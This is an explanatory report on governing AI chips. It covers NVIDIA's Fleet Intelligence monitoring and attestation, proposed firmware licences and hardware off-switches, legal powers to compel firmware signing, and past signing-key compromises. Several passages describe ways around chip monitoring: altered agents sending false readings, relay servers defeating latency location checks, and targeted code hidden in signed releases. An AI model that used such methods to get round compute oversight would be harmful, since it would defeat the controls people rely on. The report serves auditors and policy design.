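On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require non-US neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool is meant to let these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency. NVIDIA said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, the processors it sells for AI. Voltgrid News reported in *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers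 100K GPUs* (2026) that NVIDIA had not given a start date, a list of chip models or a penalty for refusing.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, calls the tool "hardware-level" location tracking. NVIDIA's own documents describe something different. Most of Fleet Intelligence is an agent, a small program that the operator installs on each server. Sorting its output by origin shows how little of it the chip itself vouches for:

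| What the tool reports | Where the information comes from | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Power, temperature, utilization and errors | The agent on the server | The operator; NVIDIA, through drivers or firmware |
| Compute zone | The operator's own entry | The operator |
| Estimated location | Reportedly, message delays to NVIDIA's servers | NVIDIA; perhaps the operator |
| Firmware measurements | The chip, which signs them | NVIDIA, if updatable firmware helps to produce them |
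| Integrity result (pass or fail) | NVIDIA's attestation service | NVIDIA |

According to its public code repository (NVIDIA, 2026), the agent reads each AI chip's power, temperature, clock speed, utilization, memory and errors, along with data on the server's processor, disks, network and drivers. It changes nothing on the machine. Because the code is open source, an operator can confirm what the agent collects, but someone could also easily build an altered copy that sends false readings.

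Attestation is harder for the operator to fake. The agent requests measurements of the chip's configuration, and the chip signs them. On Blackwell chips the signing key is fused at manufacture, and according to NVIDIA it is never exposed to software, firmware or the server. According to NVIDIA's introduction to the tool, the agent then sends the signed measurements to the company's attestation service, which compares them with reference values generated during each firmware build. Attestation runs daily or on demand. An operator who edits the agent can withhold the measurements but can't forge them without the chip's key.

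NVIDIA differs because it both signs the firmware and generates the reference values. If it released firmware with a new restriction, or without an old one, a chip running that firmware would pass attestation. The attestation feature works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. On Hopper chips such as the H100, the tool offers only monitoring data.

The chip provides the least support for rules about location. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the operator assigns each machine to a compute zone, such as a data centre or a country. The integrity check can't confirm that assignment because NVIDIA generates the reference values without knowing where any particular chip will go.

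The tool may also estimate location itself, by timing messages between the customer's systems and NVIDIA's servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* cited a Reuters report of this capability, which NVIDIA had not formally confirmed at the time. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within one thousandth of a second can't have come from more than about 150 kilometres away. If the server's software sends the reply, a smuggler could leave a server in Singapore to reply for chips in another country. A chip that signs each reply with its own key has to be nearby itself. Even with genuine replies, the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported by Voltgrid News.

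Nothing in these documents suggests that a chip stops working if its operator removes the agent. In December 2025 NVIDIA described the tool as optional and said that it could not modify the chips' operation. Less than a year later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. The November announcement went further. NVIDIA tightened the rule through its terms of business, without needing a new signature on any chip, and the penalty for refusing is presumably commercial too. That may be enough to persuade many companies. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a sales executive at one NVIDIA partner said that his firm would adopt the tool if that helped get its orders approved.

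A firmware update could turn Fleet Intelligence's reporting into enforcement. Petrie and Aarne describe a combination in which firmware stops the chip unless it has a current licence, and the regulator or manufacturer renews the licence only after auditors receive satisfactory evidence from monitoring software. NVIDIA has not announced any such plan, and the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location verification. Fleet Intelligence has no lock today, but an inventory of it should list the firmware signer as someone who could add one.

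### Licences that firmware checks

Petrie worked out the simplest version of such a lock, using security features that the H100 already appears to have. The regulator issues a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles. In Petrie's example, the file grants 10^15 cycles, enough to run a chip for about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a licence and checks that it names this chip, has a higher serial number than any licence used before, grants a reasonable allowance, and carries a valid signature from the regulator. The firmware then records the serial number and adds the licence's cycles to the chip's allowance. The allowance runs down as the chip works, and at zero the chip halts until it gets another licence.

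Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six. The task is probably simpler than the mining limit was, because the firmware doesn't have to recognize what kind of work the chip is doing.

The inventory includes two signers with very different powers. The regulator signs licences, which belong to the fourth layer. The chipmaker signs the firmware, which contains the regulator's public key. In the next release, the chipmaker could replace that key and issue licences itself, or remove the licence check. The regulator can stop a chip by withholding a licence, but it can't prevent the chipmaker from removing the check.

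Petrie argues that chipmakers probably should not decide who gets a licence, because they have a conflict of interest. The design gives that decision to somebody else, but the chipmaker can still override it, and so can anyone who steals the chipmaker's key or recruits the right employee. Petrie lists both of these attacks. One suggested safeguard is to require several regulators, perhaps two thirds of them, to sign each licence. That would protect against the theft of one regulator's key, but it would not stop the firmware signer from overriding the regulators.

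Moving the regulator's key into a fuse would stop the chipmaker from replacing it, but the check would still be in the firmware, and the next release could skip it. To prevent the firmware signer from changing the rule, a designer has to move the key, the check, the allowance and the means of stopping the chip out of the firmware's control.

### Off-switches in circuitry

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie's 2025 proposal, moves all four into its thousands of security blocks. Each block performs a simple but essential operation, such as routing data, and has its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.

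To raise its allowance, the block generates a 128-bit random number and sends it through the chip's owner to an authorizer, which might be a national regulator or a group of states. The authorizer signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring and, if the signature is valid, raises the allowance. Each request contains a new random number, so old licences can't be reused. One block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

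The firmware signer has much less power under this design because no update can change the key, skip the check or add to the allowance. A stolen firmware key therefore would not unlock a smuggled chip. The people who load fuses after manufacture also lose their influence, which is one reason Petrie prefers wiring the key into the circuit.

But the firmware signer could probably still switch chips off. Petrie suggests that one of the chip's existing microcontrollers could collect the random numbers from the blocks and hand back the licences. If that microcontroller runs updatable firmware, a new release could discard the licences, and every block would soon run out of allowance. Firmware could still read a customer's data or falsify a report, since the blocks control only whether the chip runs.

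The blocks don't contain the governance rule, either. They cannot detect whether a chip is in a forbidden country or a training run is too large. The authorizer has to judge that from other evidence, which may come from firmware or host software that somebody else signs. Petrie mentions licences for particular models as future work. Until such licences exist, an inventory of the off-switch has to include whatever the authorizer relies on.

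The authorizer's key becomes the most powerful one in the system. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences for every chip that trusts it, and anyone who destroyed all copies would permanently disable those chips. Petrie's remedies include requiring several parties to use the key together, keeping backups in different places and giving each batch of chips a different key. Using different keys matters more here than it would with firmware, because nobody can change a key in the wiring after the chip leaves the factory.

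A flaw in a block could let users escape the limit, or it could stop legitimate work, and no update could repair the circuit. Petrie proposes putting several independently designed types of block on each chip, so that an attacker would need a separate way past each type. Auditors could take apart a sample of finished chips and compare the circuits with the design to catch changes secretly made at the factory.

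Petrie's 2024 paper proposed starting with firmware, because new hardware would take a long time to arrive, and adding a hardware version to new chips two to four years later. Both versions would use the same licence format. Chips sold before the change would stay under the firmware signer's control for as long as they worked.

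## Finding out who can order the signer to sign

A government with legal power over a company that holds a signing key can order the company to sign a particular image. Chips will accept that image like any other release, and the key never has to leave the company's hardware security module. An inventory that names a company as the signer should therefore also name the governments that can order it to sign.

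The FBI's dispute with Apple in 2016 left a detailed public record of such an order. No appeals court ruled on it, but the filings describe what the government wanted signed, why it needed Apple, and how much protection limiting the software to one device would have given.

### The San Bernardino iPhone

On 2 December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone 5c that Farook had used for work. The FBI had a search warrant and the consent of the phone's owner, the county health department that employed Farook, but it did not have the passcode.

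The phone encrypted its files using both the passcode and a 256-bit number fused into the phone at manufacture, so the FBI wanted to guess the passcode on the phone itself. The Justice Department's application to the court, *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (2016), lists three ways Apple's software made this difficult. An optional setting destroyed the encryption keys after ten wrong guesses, and the FBI suspected that Farook's phone had it switched on. The software also imposed delays of up to an hour between guesses, and somebody had to type each guess by hand.

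On 16 February 2016, federal magistrate judge Sheri Pym signed the *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search*. The order required Apple to bypass the erase setting, let the FBI submit guesses electronically, and make sure its software added no delay between guesses. Apple could do this by supplying a signed start-up file that would run from the phone's temporary memory and leave the installed operating system and Farook's data unchanged, or by another method if the government agreed.

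The order did not require Apple to decrypt anything or give up a key. But the FBI could not do the job alone, because an iPhone starts only operating-system software that Apple has signed. In a brief of 10 March, the U.S. Department of Justice (2016) said that the FBI would need both Apple's source code (the human-readable form of the software) and its signing key. A skilled outsider might have written a suitable program without the source code, but the phone would not have run it without Apple's signature.

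### Control of the signature as a legal argument

The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to do their work. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to uphold an order requiring the New York Telephone Company to help the FBI record the numbers dialled from certain lines. Under that precedent, a court considers how closely the company is connected to the matter, how much the order would burden it, and whether its help is necessary.

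The Justice Department argued that Apple was closely involved because it controlled which software could run on its phones long after selling them. That control also made Apple's help necessary, since nobody else could supply the signature. Chip designers who fuse one company's public key into every chip keep attackers out, but they also give a court a reason to direct its order at that company.

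Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The Justice Department replied that Apple had more than 100,000 employees and offered to pay reasonable costs. It also cited two cases from around 1980 in which courts had made telephone companies program computers to trace calls. In its reply of 15 March, Apple (2016) pointed out that the programming in one of those cases took less than a minute, and that both companies already used the tracing functions themselves. Apple would have had to design, test and validate a new operating system that it considered too dangerous to create.

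A chipmaker might have more trouble showing that an order imposes a heavy burden. If its engineers keep an unrestricted version of the firmware for testing, the company could lift a compute limit by doing little more than signing that version. NVIDIA's faulty RTX 3060 driver removed the card's mining limit because it contained code meant for internal development.

### One phone or every phone

The government offered to limit the file to Farook's phone by having Apple include the phone's unique identifier in it. The Justice Department argued that someone who stole the file couldn't use it on another phone, because changing the identifier would invalidate the signature. It called Apple's source code and signature "the keys to the kingdom" and argued that if Apple could guard those, it could guard this file.

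Apple engineer Erik Neuenschwander replied that the company builds one operating system for each model, rather than for each phone, and adds a personalized signature when a phone installs it. He wrote that once the altered system existed, Apple or a malicious person with sufficient access could prepare it for another phone of the same model in minutes.

Both descriptions can be true. The identifier stops someone who has the file but cannot get a new signature from using it on a second phone, but Apple can still sign another file for that phone, by choice or under a court order. Apple also does most of the engineering for the first order, so each later order is less burdensome and harder to resist on that ground.

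More orders were likely. In its motion to vacate the order, Apple cited the Manhattan district attorney, who had 155 to 160 devices he wanted to open, and officials in Sacramento, who had more than 100 (introduction reproduced by the BrokeAndBroker blog in *READ FULL-TEXT Apple Inc Motion To Vacate*, 2016). *Apple's legal arguments in iPhone encryption case* (AFP, 2016) reported that Apple expected to need full-time staff in a new "hacking" department to handle such requests.

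Apple also predicted that foreign governments would demand the same tool. The Justice Department answered that any such pressure came from Apple's decision to do business abroad. An American order would have made a foreign demand easier to meet, because the tool would already exist, but it would not have given another government any new legal power over Apple.

Apple also argued that software is speech, so the government could not constitutionally force it to write code it objected to, and that Congress had declined to create the power the FBI was asking a court to use. It asked what would prevent a later order to switch on a phone's microphone or track its user. The All Writs Act doesn't list which software changes a court may order, but an order under it must support an existing proceeding. An American court would therefore need a warrant or a lawsuit as the basis for ordering a change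 to the rules on an AI chip.

### An ending without an appeal

The court had scheduled a hearing for 22 March. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*, the government asked for a delay the day before, because an outside party might be able to unlock the phone. On 28 March it told the court that it had accessed the data without Apple. Pym cancelled her order the next day in the *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* and dismissed both sides' motions as moot, so she never ruled on Apple's objections.

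The Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist* records a similar case in New York, where a magistrate judge had refused on 29 February to make Apple help unlock a phone in a drug investigation. The government asked a district judge to reconsider, then withdrew the request in April after somebody supplied the passcode. Neither dispute produced a ruling on appeal, so it remains unsettled whether an American court can use the All Writs Act to make a company write and sign an update.

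In a footnote, the Justice Department also raised the possibility that Apple could, if it preferred, hand over its source code and signing key and let the government do the programming. It cited a 2014 appeal decision that upheld penalties against the email company Lavabit, which had failed to comply with an order that included producing a private encryption key. Apple wrote that the security implications of such a handover would be "catastrophic".

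A company ordered to sign one file knows about that file and can challenge the order. A government that holds the key can sign as many files as it likes, for any device that trusts the key, without telling the company. Keeping the key in a hardware module that cannot export it would make an order to hand over the key harder to carry out, but would not prevent an order to sign with the module.

### Secret notices in the United Kingdom

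Apple published a letter to its customers on the day of Pym's order, and dozens of companies and organizations later filed briefs in the case. But a company that receives a technical capability notice under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 may not reveal that the notice exists without a government minister's permission.

A notice requires a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to assist with certain warrants and requests for data, and can require it to remove encryption or other protection it has applied. A minister issues the notice, and a Judicial Commissioner, who has held senior judicial office, must approve it. If the recipient asks for a review, the minister must consult a technical board and a Judicial Commissioner. Complaints can go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialist court that sometimes sits in private. Amendments made in 2024 restrict the changes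 a company can make to its systems during a review.

The Act does not mention firmware signing, but this power could probably reach it. A notice can support warrants for "equipment interference", the legal term for hacking a device, and a signed update is one way to carry out such a warrant. Applying the power to AI chips is harder for two reasons. The signer would have to count as a telecommunications operator, a broad category that fits a cloud company more easily than a chip designer. Equipment interference warrants are also meant for obtaining information, so they are more likely to cover an update that copies a customer's data than one that lifts a compute limit or shuts down a chip.

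A separate power, the national security notice, has a wider purpose. It lets a minister make an operator take other steps considered necessary for national security. The same secrecy rule applies, and a Judicial Commissioner must also approve the notice. The minister cannot use it mainly to avoid getting a warrant that the law requires.

In February 2025, press reports revealed that the government had served Apple with a technical capability notice the month before. The government reportedly demanded access to encrypted iCloud backups, including those of users outside Britain. Apple did not confirm the notice, but it stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in the UK. In April, the Tribunal rejected the government's request to keep secret even the basic facts of Apple's legal challenge.

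In August 2025 the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the press reported that Britain had issued a second notice in September, limited to British users' data. Apple was still withholding the stronger encryption in the UK at that point. Both notices reportedly concerned stored backups rather than updates, but they show why a signer's public silence is weak evidence that no government has given it an order.

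### Australia's limit on systemic weaknesses

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 comes closer to naming the signer. It applies to many kinds of provider, including companies that develop, supply or update software for electronic services with users in Australia. It could plausibly cover a chipmaker whose firmware runs in an Australian cloud data centre.

The Act provides for two kinds of compulsory notice. A technical assistance notice requires a company to give help it can already give, and the head of a security or police agency can issue one. A technical capability notice requires the company to build something new, and both the Attorney-General and the communications minister must approve it. A company with a working signing system may not need to build anything new. If an agency wrote the code itself, or the company already had a suitable image, a technical assistance notice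 might be enough to obtain a signature.

Neither notice may require a company to introduce a "systemic weakness" into a form of electronic protection such as encryption or authentication. The Act defines this as a weakness that affects a whole class of technology, but not one introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person. The Act also bars measures likely to endanger the security of other people's information.

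Under this definition, much of the San Bernardino argument would be about whether the signed file created a material risk to other users. The government would point to the identifier that tied the file to one phone, and Apple would respond that someone could quickly adapt the software to another. The Act therefore doesn't rule out targeted updates, although a provider could argue that a particular one was unsafe.

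The legal limit may help even less against misuse of a governance rule. A firmware image that exempts one laboratory from a compute limit doesn't expose anybody's information, and a compute limit may not count as electronic protection. A notice would still have to be reasonable and proportionate, and serve one of the Act's purposes, such as enforcing the law against serious crimes or protecting national security.

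Anyone who reveals a notice without authorization faces up to five years in prison, though a company may publish the number of notices it has received over a period of at least six months. No judge has to approve a notice in advance. A company facing a technical capability notice can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a former judge. The Attorney-General must consider their report but makes the final decision, which the company can challenge in court.

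### What the Chip Security Act would require

The US Chip Security Act would create a different kind of duty, one that is public and applies to all exports of certain AI chips. Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster led it in the House, and Republican Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version. On 28 June, Huizenga offered a revised text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the annual defence bill.

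Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips exported to, or moved within, foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern. Before that, the Secretary would have to report to Congress on suitable methods within 210 days and propose regulations within 270 days.

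The definition is wide. It covers any mechanism based on software, firmware or hardware, as well as physical security. Examples include:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- regular statements from a US-headquartered or otherwise trusted company that it can account for all the chips;
- location checks that time messages to trusted servers.

The company statements that the bill calls "attestations" are assurances from people, not measurements signed by a chip. Commerce could therefore satisfy the Act without changing any firmware.

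Huizenga's text also provides that nothing in it "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (stopping a chip outside an approved area). The same applies to location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

This clause, read literally, removes any duty to require a kill switch but does not clearly forbid one. The distinction matters because Commerce would study further methods within two years, including ways to prevent unauthorized use of the chips, and could then require "enhanced" mechanisms. A court might read the clause as a prohibition, but Congress could settle the question by writing an explicit prohibition.

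The hardware clause also matters for signing because, if Commerce wanted location checks without new hardware, it would have to rely on software or firmware, and NVIDIA signs the firmware on its own chips. A public duty to verify location would then depend on the signer that could most easily remove the check. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which assessed the version that a House committee approved in March, estimated that the export control agency would need ten more employees to write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Those tasks would leave little capacity for examining each firmware release.

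The sponsors argue that better detection would allow looser controls elsewhere. According to the findings in the original bill, *Chip Security Act* (2025), better detection could allow larger and faster shipments to more international partners. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, argues that the bill would make export controls more effective against smuggling to China.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA's private position may differ. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review interview, reported that company representatives had told Foster they could implement the measures. Foster said they never put this in writing,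 and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. But the company's Fleet Intelligence monitoring tool makes it hard to argue that all location reporting is impossible.

Lawmakers have weakened the bill since 2025. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the original with the March 2026 version and found that the deadline for the first mechanisms had grown from 180 days to a year. The original required Commerce to mandate enhanced mechanisms that it judged appropriate, while the March version only allowed it to. The March version required a rule on reporting chips whose location or status the mechanism could not confirm, but Huizenga's June version provides only that Commerce "may" include one.

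The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the defence bill passed by the full House with a version from the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Congress still had to agree on a final text. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had, for the first time, signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the defence bill. This improved the prospects for tighter chip controls but did not guarantee that they would include the Chip Security Act.

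Foster already plans to go beyond a duty to report and create a power to stop chips. He told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in the new year to require operating licences for advanced AI chips. A chip would need a verified licence before it could connect.

### China's questions about the H20

The H20 is an AI chip that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier US export limits. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after NVIDIA announced that it expected to resume sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and claimed that US experts had called NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either feature. NVIDIA denied that its chips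 had backdoors and soon published its post against kill switches.

China also had a commercial reason to voice suspicion publicly, since it wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. But its concern holds even if no one finds a backdoor in the H20, because NVIDIA is an American company, and an American court or agency might one day order it to sign different firmware. NVIDIA's denial could not rule that out, even if it was true.

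China can question NVIDIA, restrict its sales and tell Chinese data centres to refuse updates, though refusing them would leave the data centres without security repairs. But it cannot command the signer or take part in an American court's review of an order.

The Chinese government also objected in July 2026 to plans to put three export control measures into the US defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It could respond because the proposals were public, and would have had no such opportunity if an American court had given NVIDIA a secret order.

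### Public duties and secret orders

Suppose the US Commerce Department publishes a rule that every exported AI chip must respond to location checks. NVIDIA adds the function to its next firmware release and signs it. Buyers can read the rule, argue against it, test the firmware or choose another supplier. Now suppose a government secretly orders NVIDIA to sign a firmware image that copies data from one customer's chips. The chips would accept both images because they check them with the same public key.

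The customer may be unable to contest the secret order because it doesn't know the order exists. Only NVIDIA could object, and it would not be the main victim. A judge's approval helps, but the judge may hear only from the government and perhaps the signer. A duty imposed publicly can also be harmful or badly designed, but the people it affects have a chance to show why.

An unusual firmware image sent to one data centre might attract attention. To avoid this, the signer could put the code in a normal release for everyone and activate it only on chips with certain serial numbers. Public logs of signed updates could expose an image made for one data centre, but somebody would still have to find a condition hidden in the normal release.

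A public rule can make later secret orders easier. Once every chip has a location check or a licence check, a government may no longer need new code to act against one customer. It could order the server operator to record extra information, or order the licence issuer to withhold a renewal. Anyone assessing a public rule should therefore ask how a secret order could later use the mechanism.

For an international agreement, the most dangerous order might be one that the chip's owner welcomes. A government could order a chipmaker in its jurisdiction to sign firmware that lifts the agreed compute limit for a national laboratory. The laboratory would have no reason to complain, and the chipmaker could be legally required to keep the order secret. The order would harm the other parties to the agreement, but they might have no right to appear before the court or official reviewing it.

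### What to ask a signer

An auditor should first establish which states can command the signer. The country where the company is incorporated is an obvious candidate, but other states may have power over its subsidiaries, its employees or the building that holds its signing equipment. A state may also put pressure on the company by threatening its sales in that country. The auditor should find out whether each state could demand a single signature, the key itself, or the help of an employee who can operate the equipment. The auditor should also check the same things for suppliers that sign other components a governance rule depends on.

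The auditor should then ask whether an order could be kept secret, and from whom. In some companies, one lawyer and a few engineers could receive an order and carry it out without the board knowing. The signer should be able to say who would review the order, whether that reviewer is independent of the agency asking for it, and whether the company could wait for the result before signing, since an appeal helps much less once the signed image is in use.

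The remaining question is whether the signer could tell anyone about a secret order. Some companies regularly publish a statement, called a warrant canary, that they have received no secret orders, and intend to stop publishing it if one arrives. The legal status of warrant canaries is uncertain in many countries, and a missing statement does not identify the affected chips. A contract may promise to notify customers "unless prohibited by law", but that exception covers the orders customers most need to hear about. If the signer could not disclose an order, its silence is not evidence that it has never received one.

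## How signing arrangements have been compromised

A government can order a company to sign an update, but an intruder may get a valid signature without the company knowing. This happened in 2018 to ASUS, a Taiwanese computer maker. *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019), a technical report by Kaspersky, the Russian security company that discovered the attack, describes how somebody sent ASUS customers altered software with genuine ASUS signatures.

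### ShadowHammer

The attackers altered ASUS Live Update, a Windows program that came with most ASUS computers and fetched new applications, drivers and firmware. They took a genuine copy from March 2015, inserted their own code and signed the result in ASUS's name. According to a Kaspersky press release (2019), ASUS's official update servers delivered it to customers between at least June and November 2018.

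Once installed, the program compared the addresses of the computer's network adapters with a built-in list. If it found a match, it fetched more code from a server whose name resembled that of an ASUS site. On all other computers it did almost nothing, so their owners had little reason to suspect it.

Kaspersky extracted more than 600 addresses from over 200 samples of the program. The number of intended victims could be higher or lower, because other samples may contain other lists, all users of a Huawei modem shared one of the addresses, and some lists paired two addresses to identify a single machine. Nobody has publicly identified the victims or explained how the attackers got their addresses.

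More than 57,000 Kaspersky customers had the altered program. Symantec's *ASUS Software Updates Used for Supply Chain Attacks* reported at least 13,000 among the company's own customers. Beyond these counts, Kaspersky estimated a worldwide total of over a million, and Symantec estimated up to half a million. ASUS (2019) wrote of "a small number of devices", which may refer only to the computers on the attackers' lists.

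Kaspersky found the program on 29 January 2019, after the attack had ended. The company had recently changed its antivirus software to look for suspicious code hidden inside legitimate programs. Users had seen signs of the attack earlier. In June 2018, a Reddit user posted a picture of a "critical" ASUS update with no name or version number. Another user uploaded a file to a malware-checking site, but the file was apparently the ordinary updater, not the update that the updater had received. When another user asked about a similar update in September, ASUS suggested a virus scan.

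How the attackers obtained the signatures is still unknown. They used two certificates, which are files that link a public key to a named company. Kaspersky thinks they either copied the certificates and their private keys or used a computer on ASUS's network that had them installed. In its press release, Kaspersky calls the certificates "stolen", but the technical evidence doesn't establish that. The genuine updates Kaspersky examined carried a different certificate, of a type whose private key has to stay in special hardware. Kaspersky believes the attackers could not reach that hardware. If so, ASUS had protected its current key fairly well, but customers' computers still trusted older, less protected keys.

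ASUS had used the two certificates to sign at least 3,000 genuine files, so revoking the certificates risked disrupting legitimate software. A month after Kaspersky's warning, ASUS was still signing new software with one of the certificates. The company released a repaired version of Live Update with extra checks.

Kaspersky also found similar malicious code in signed programs from three other Asian firms connected with video games: Electronics Extreme, Innovative Extremist and Zepetto. It linked the operation to a group known as Barium or APT41. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Seven International Cyber Defendants, Including “Apt41” Actors, Charged* (2020) describes intrusions tracked under those names that included the theft of signing certificates, but it does not mention ASUS.

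Official databases listed the attack almost seven years after its discovery. On 17 December 2025, ASUS published a record of it, *CVE-2025-59374* (CVE Program, 2025), with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities the same day. Arghire's *CISA Warns of Exploited Flaw in Asus Update Tool* explains that CISA's warning refers to the 2018 attack and that federal agencies had three weeks to deal with any remaining copies of the compromised software. According to the CVE record, no product that ASUS still supports is affected.

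ASUS Live Update was a Windows program that delivered firmware. Kaspersky did not report any altered chip firmware, and an AI chip would reject an ASUS signature. But the attackers' method of choosing victims would also work on chips if a signed release for every customer contained code that activated only on chips with certain serial numbers. Attestation would then correctly show the same firmware on every chip.

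### Keys leaked by suppliers

In March 2023 an extortion group called Money Message broke into MSI, another Taiwanese computer maker. The group demanded $4 million and claimed to have taken 1.5 terabytes of data, according to BleepingComputer. In early April MSI confirmed the intrusion and told customers to download firmware only from its official website, as Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* (2023) reported. MSI did not pay, so the group started publishing the files.

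The published files included private signing keys. Binarly, a firmware security company, found keys for signing the firmware of 57 MSI products and keys for a lower-level check called Intel Boot Guard. For Boot Guard, it first counted 116 affected products in May, but its *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) listed 166 in July.

Boot Guard is a form of secure boot for computers with Intel processors. Before the main firmware starts, code signed by Intel checks that the computer's manufacturer approved it. The manufacturer burns a hash of its public key into fuses, and the check depends on that hash. Anyone with the leaked private keys can therefore sign altered firmware that an affected computer will accept as genuine.

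Matrosov and Pagani (2025) explain in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* that computers remain vulnerable years after a key leaks because nobody can change the hash burned into their fuses. MSI could use a new key for new models, but its existing machines would still trust the old one. Binarly warned that revoking such keys can take years and that some designs make it impossible.

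A debugging key from the leaked MSI files also turned up on devices from HP, Lenovo and three smaller companies. Binarly thought the key might be left over from development, and factories should have kept it out of finished machines. Binarly had already found Intel and Supermicro devices that relied on a Boot Guard key leaked in 2022 from LCFC, which makes computers for Lenovo. Binarly suspected that Intel had been generating keys for several manufacturers, but Intel told BleepingComputer that manufacturers generate their own.

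That disagreement matters to anyone trying to list who can sign firmware. A manufacturer may think it is the only holder of a key that a supplier created and gave to others. An auditor who only asked the manufacturer who has access to its signing equipment would miss the other copies. The auditor would need to know who generated the key, where, and whether the same public key appears in other companies' products.

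The leak seems to have done less damage than it could have. Binarly compared the firmware on MSI's website with earlier releases and concluded that the intruders had not planted malicious code. An attacker also has to get altered firmware onto a computer before the signature is useful. One security executive quoted in Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* (2023) considered the threat to MSI devices relatively low for this reason. This obstacle is much weaker when the computer's owner is the one who wants to install altered firmware, as an owner trying to escape a governance rule would.

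Clevo, a Taiwanese company that makes laptops for other brands, leaked its own private Boot Guard keys by including them in a firmware update package that it released publicly. Thierry Laurion, a firmware developer, noticed them and alerted Binarly in March 2025. In October, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, published a warning titled *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025). Clevo had reportedly withdrawn the package by then but had not announced a remedy.

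GBHackers reported that Binarly found the leaked keys in use in 15 firmware images for 10 devices, including a Gigabyte laptop released in 2025. These counts cover only the firmware that Binarly had collected. Other companies sell Clevo's laptops under their own names, so an owner may never have heard of Clevo, even though its key protects the machine.

In PKfail, which Binarly disclosed in 2024, computer makers sold products that still contained test keys. Firmware suppliers include a test key in the sample code they give computer makers, who are supposed to replace it with their own. The key serves as the "platform key", which controls the lists of software that a PC's Secure Boot will accept or reject. One supplier, AMI, had named its test certificates "DO NOT TRUST", but Acer, Dell, Lenovo, Intel and others still sold computers that trusted them.

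At least one of the matching private keys became public. In January 2023, somebody posted source code and keys from the manufacturer AAeon on the software-sharing site GitHub, where they stayed until June. Binarly later found the problem while extending its scanning software to examine Secure Boot settings.

Matrosov and Pagani then looked at 80,000 firmware images from more than ten years and found that about 10 percent used keys not meant for finished products. The share was 8 percent among images from the most recent four years. Members of the public later uploaded 13,125 images to a free checking service, and 10.5 percent had the same problem. The two results are close, although people who upload firmware are not a random sample of computer owners. According to the slides for LABScon's *PKfail* (2024), the uploads included firmware for cash machines, payment terminals and voting machines.

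A PC keeps its platform key in rewritable memory, so a firmware update can replace it. This made PKfail much easier to repair than the Boot Guard leaks. By October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found almost no affected firmware from that year. Older computers remain exposed if their manufacturers never issued an update or their owners never installed it.

A chipmaker that keeps unrestricted firmware for testing also needs development chips that accept it. PKfail shows how ordinary products can end up accepting test keys simply because someone forgot a step. An inspector could check for this by taking chips from normal shipments and confirming that they reject every known test key.

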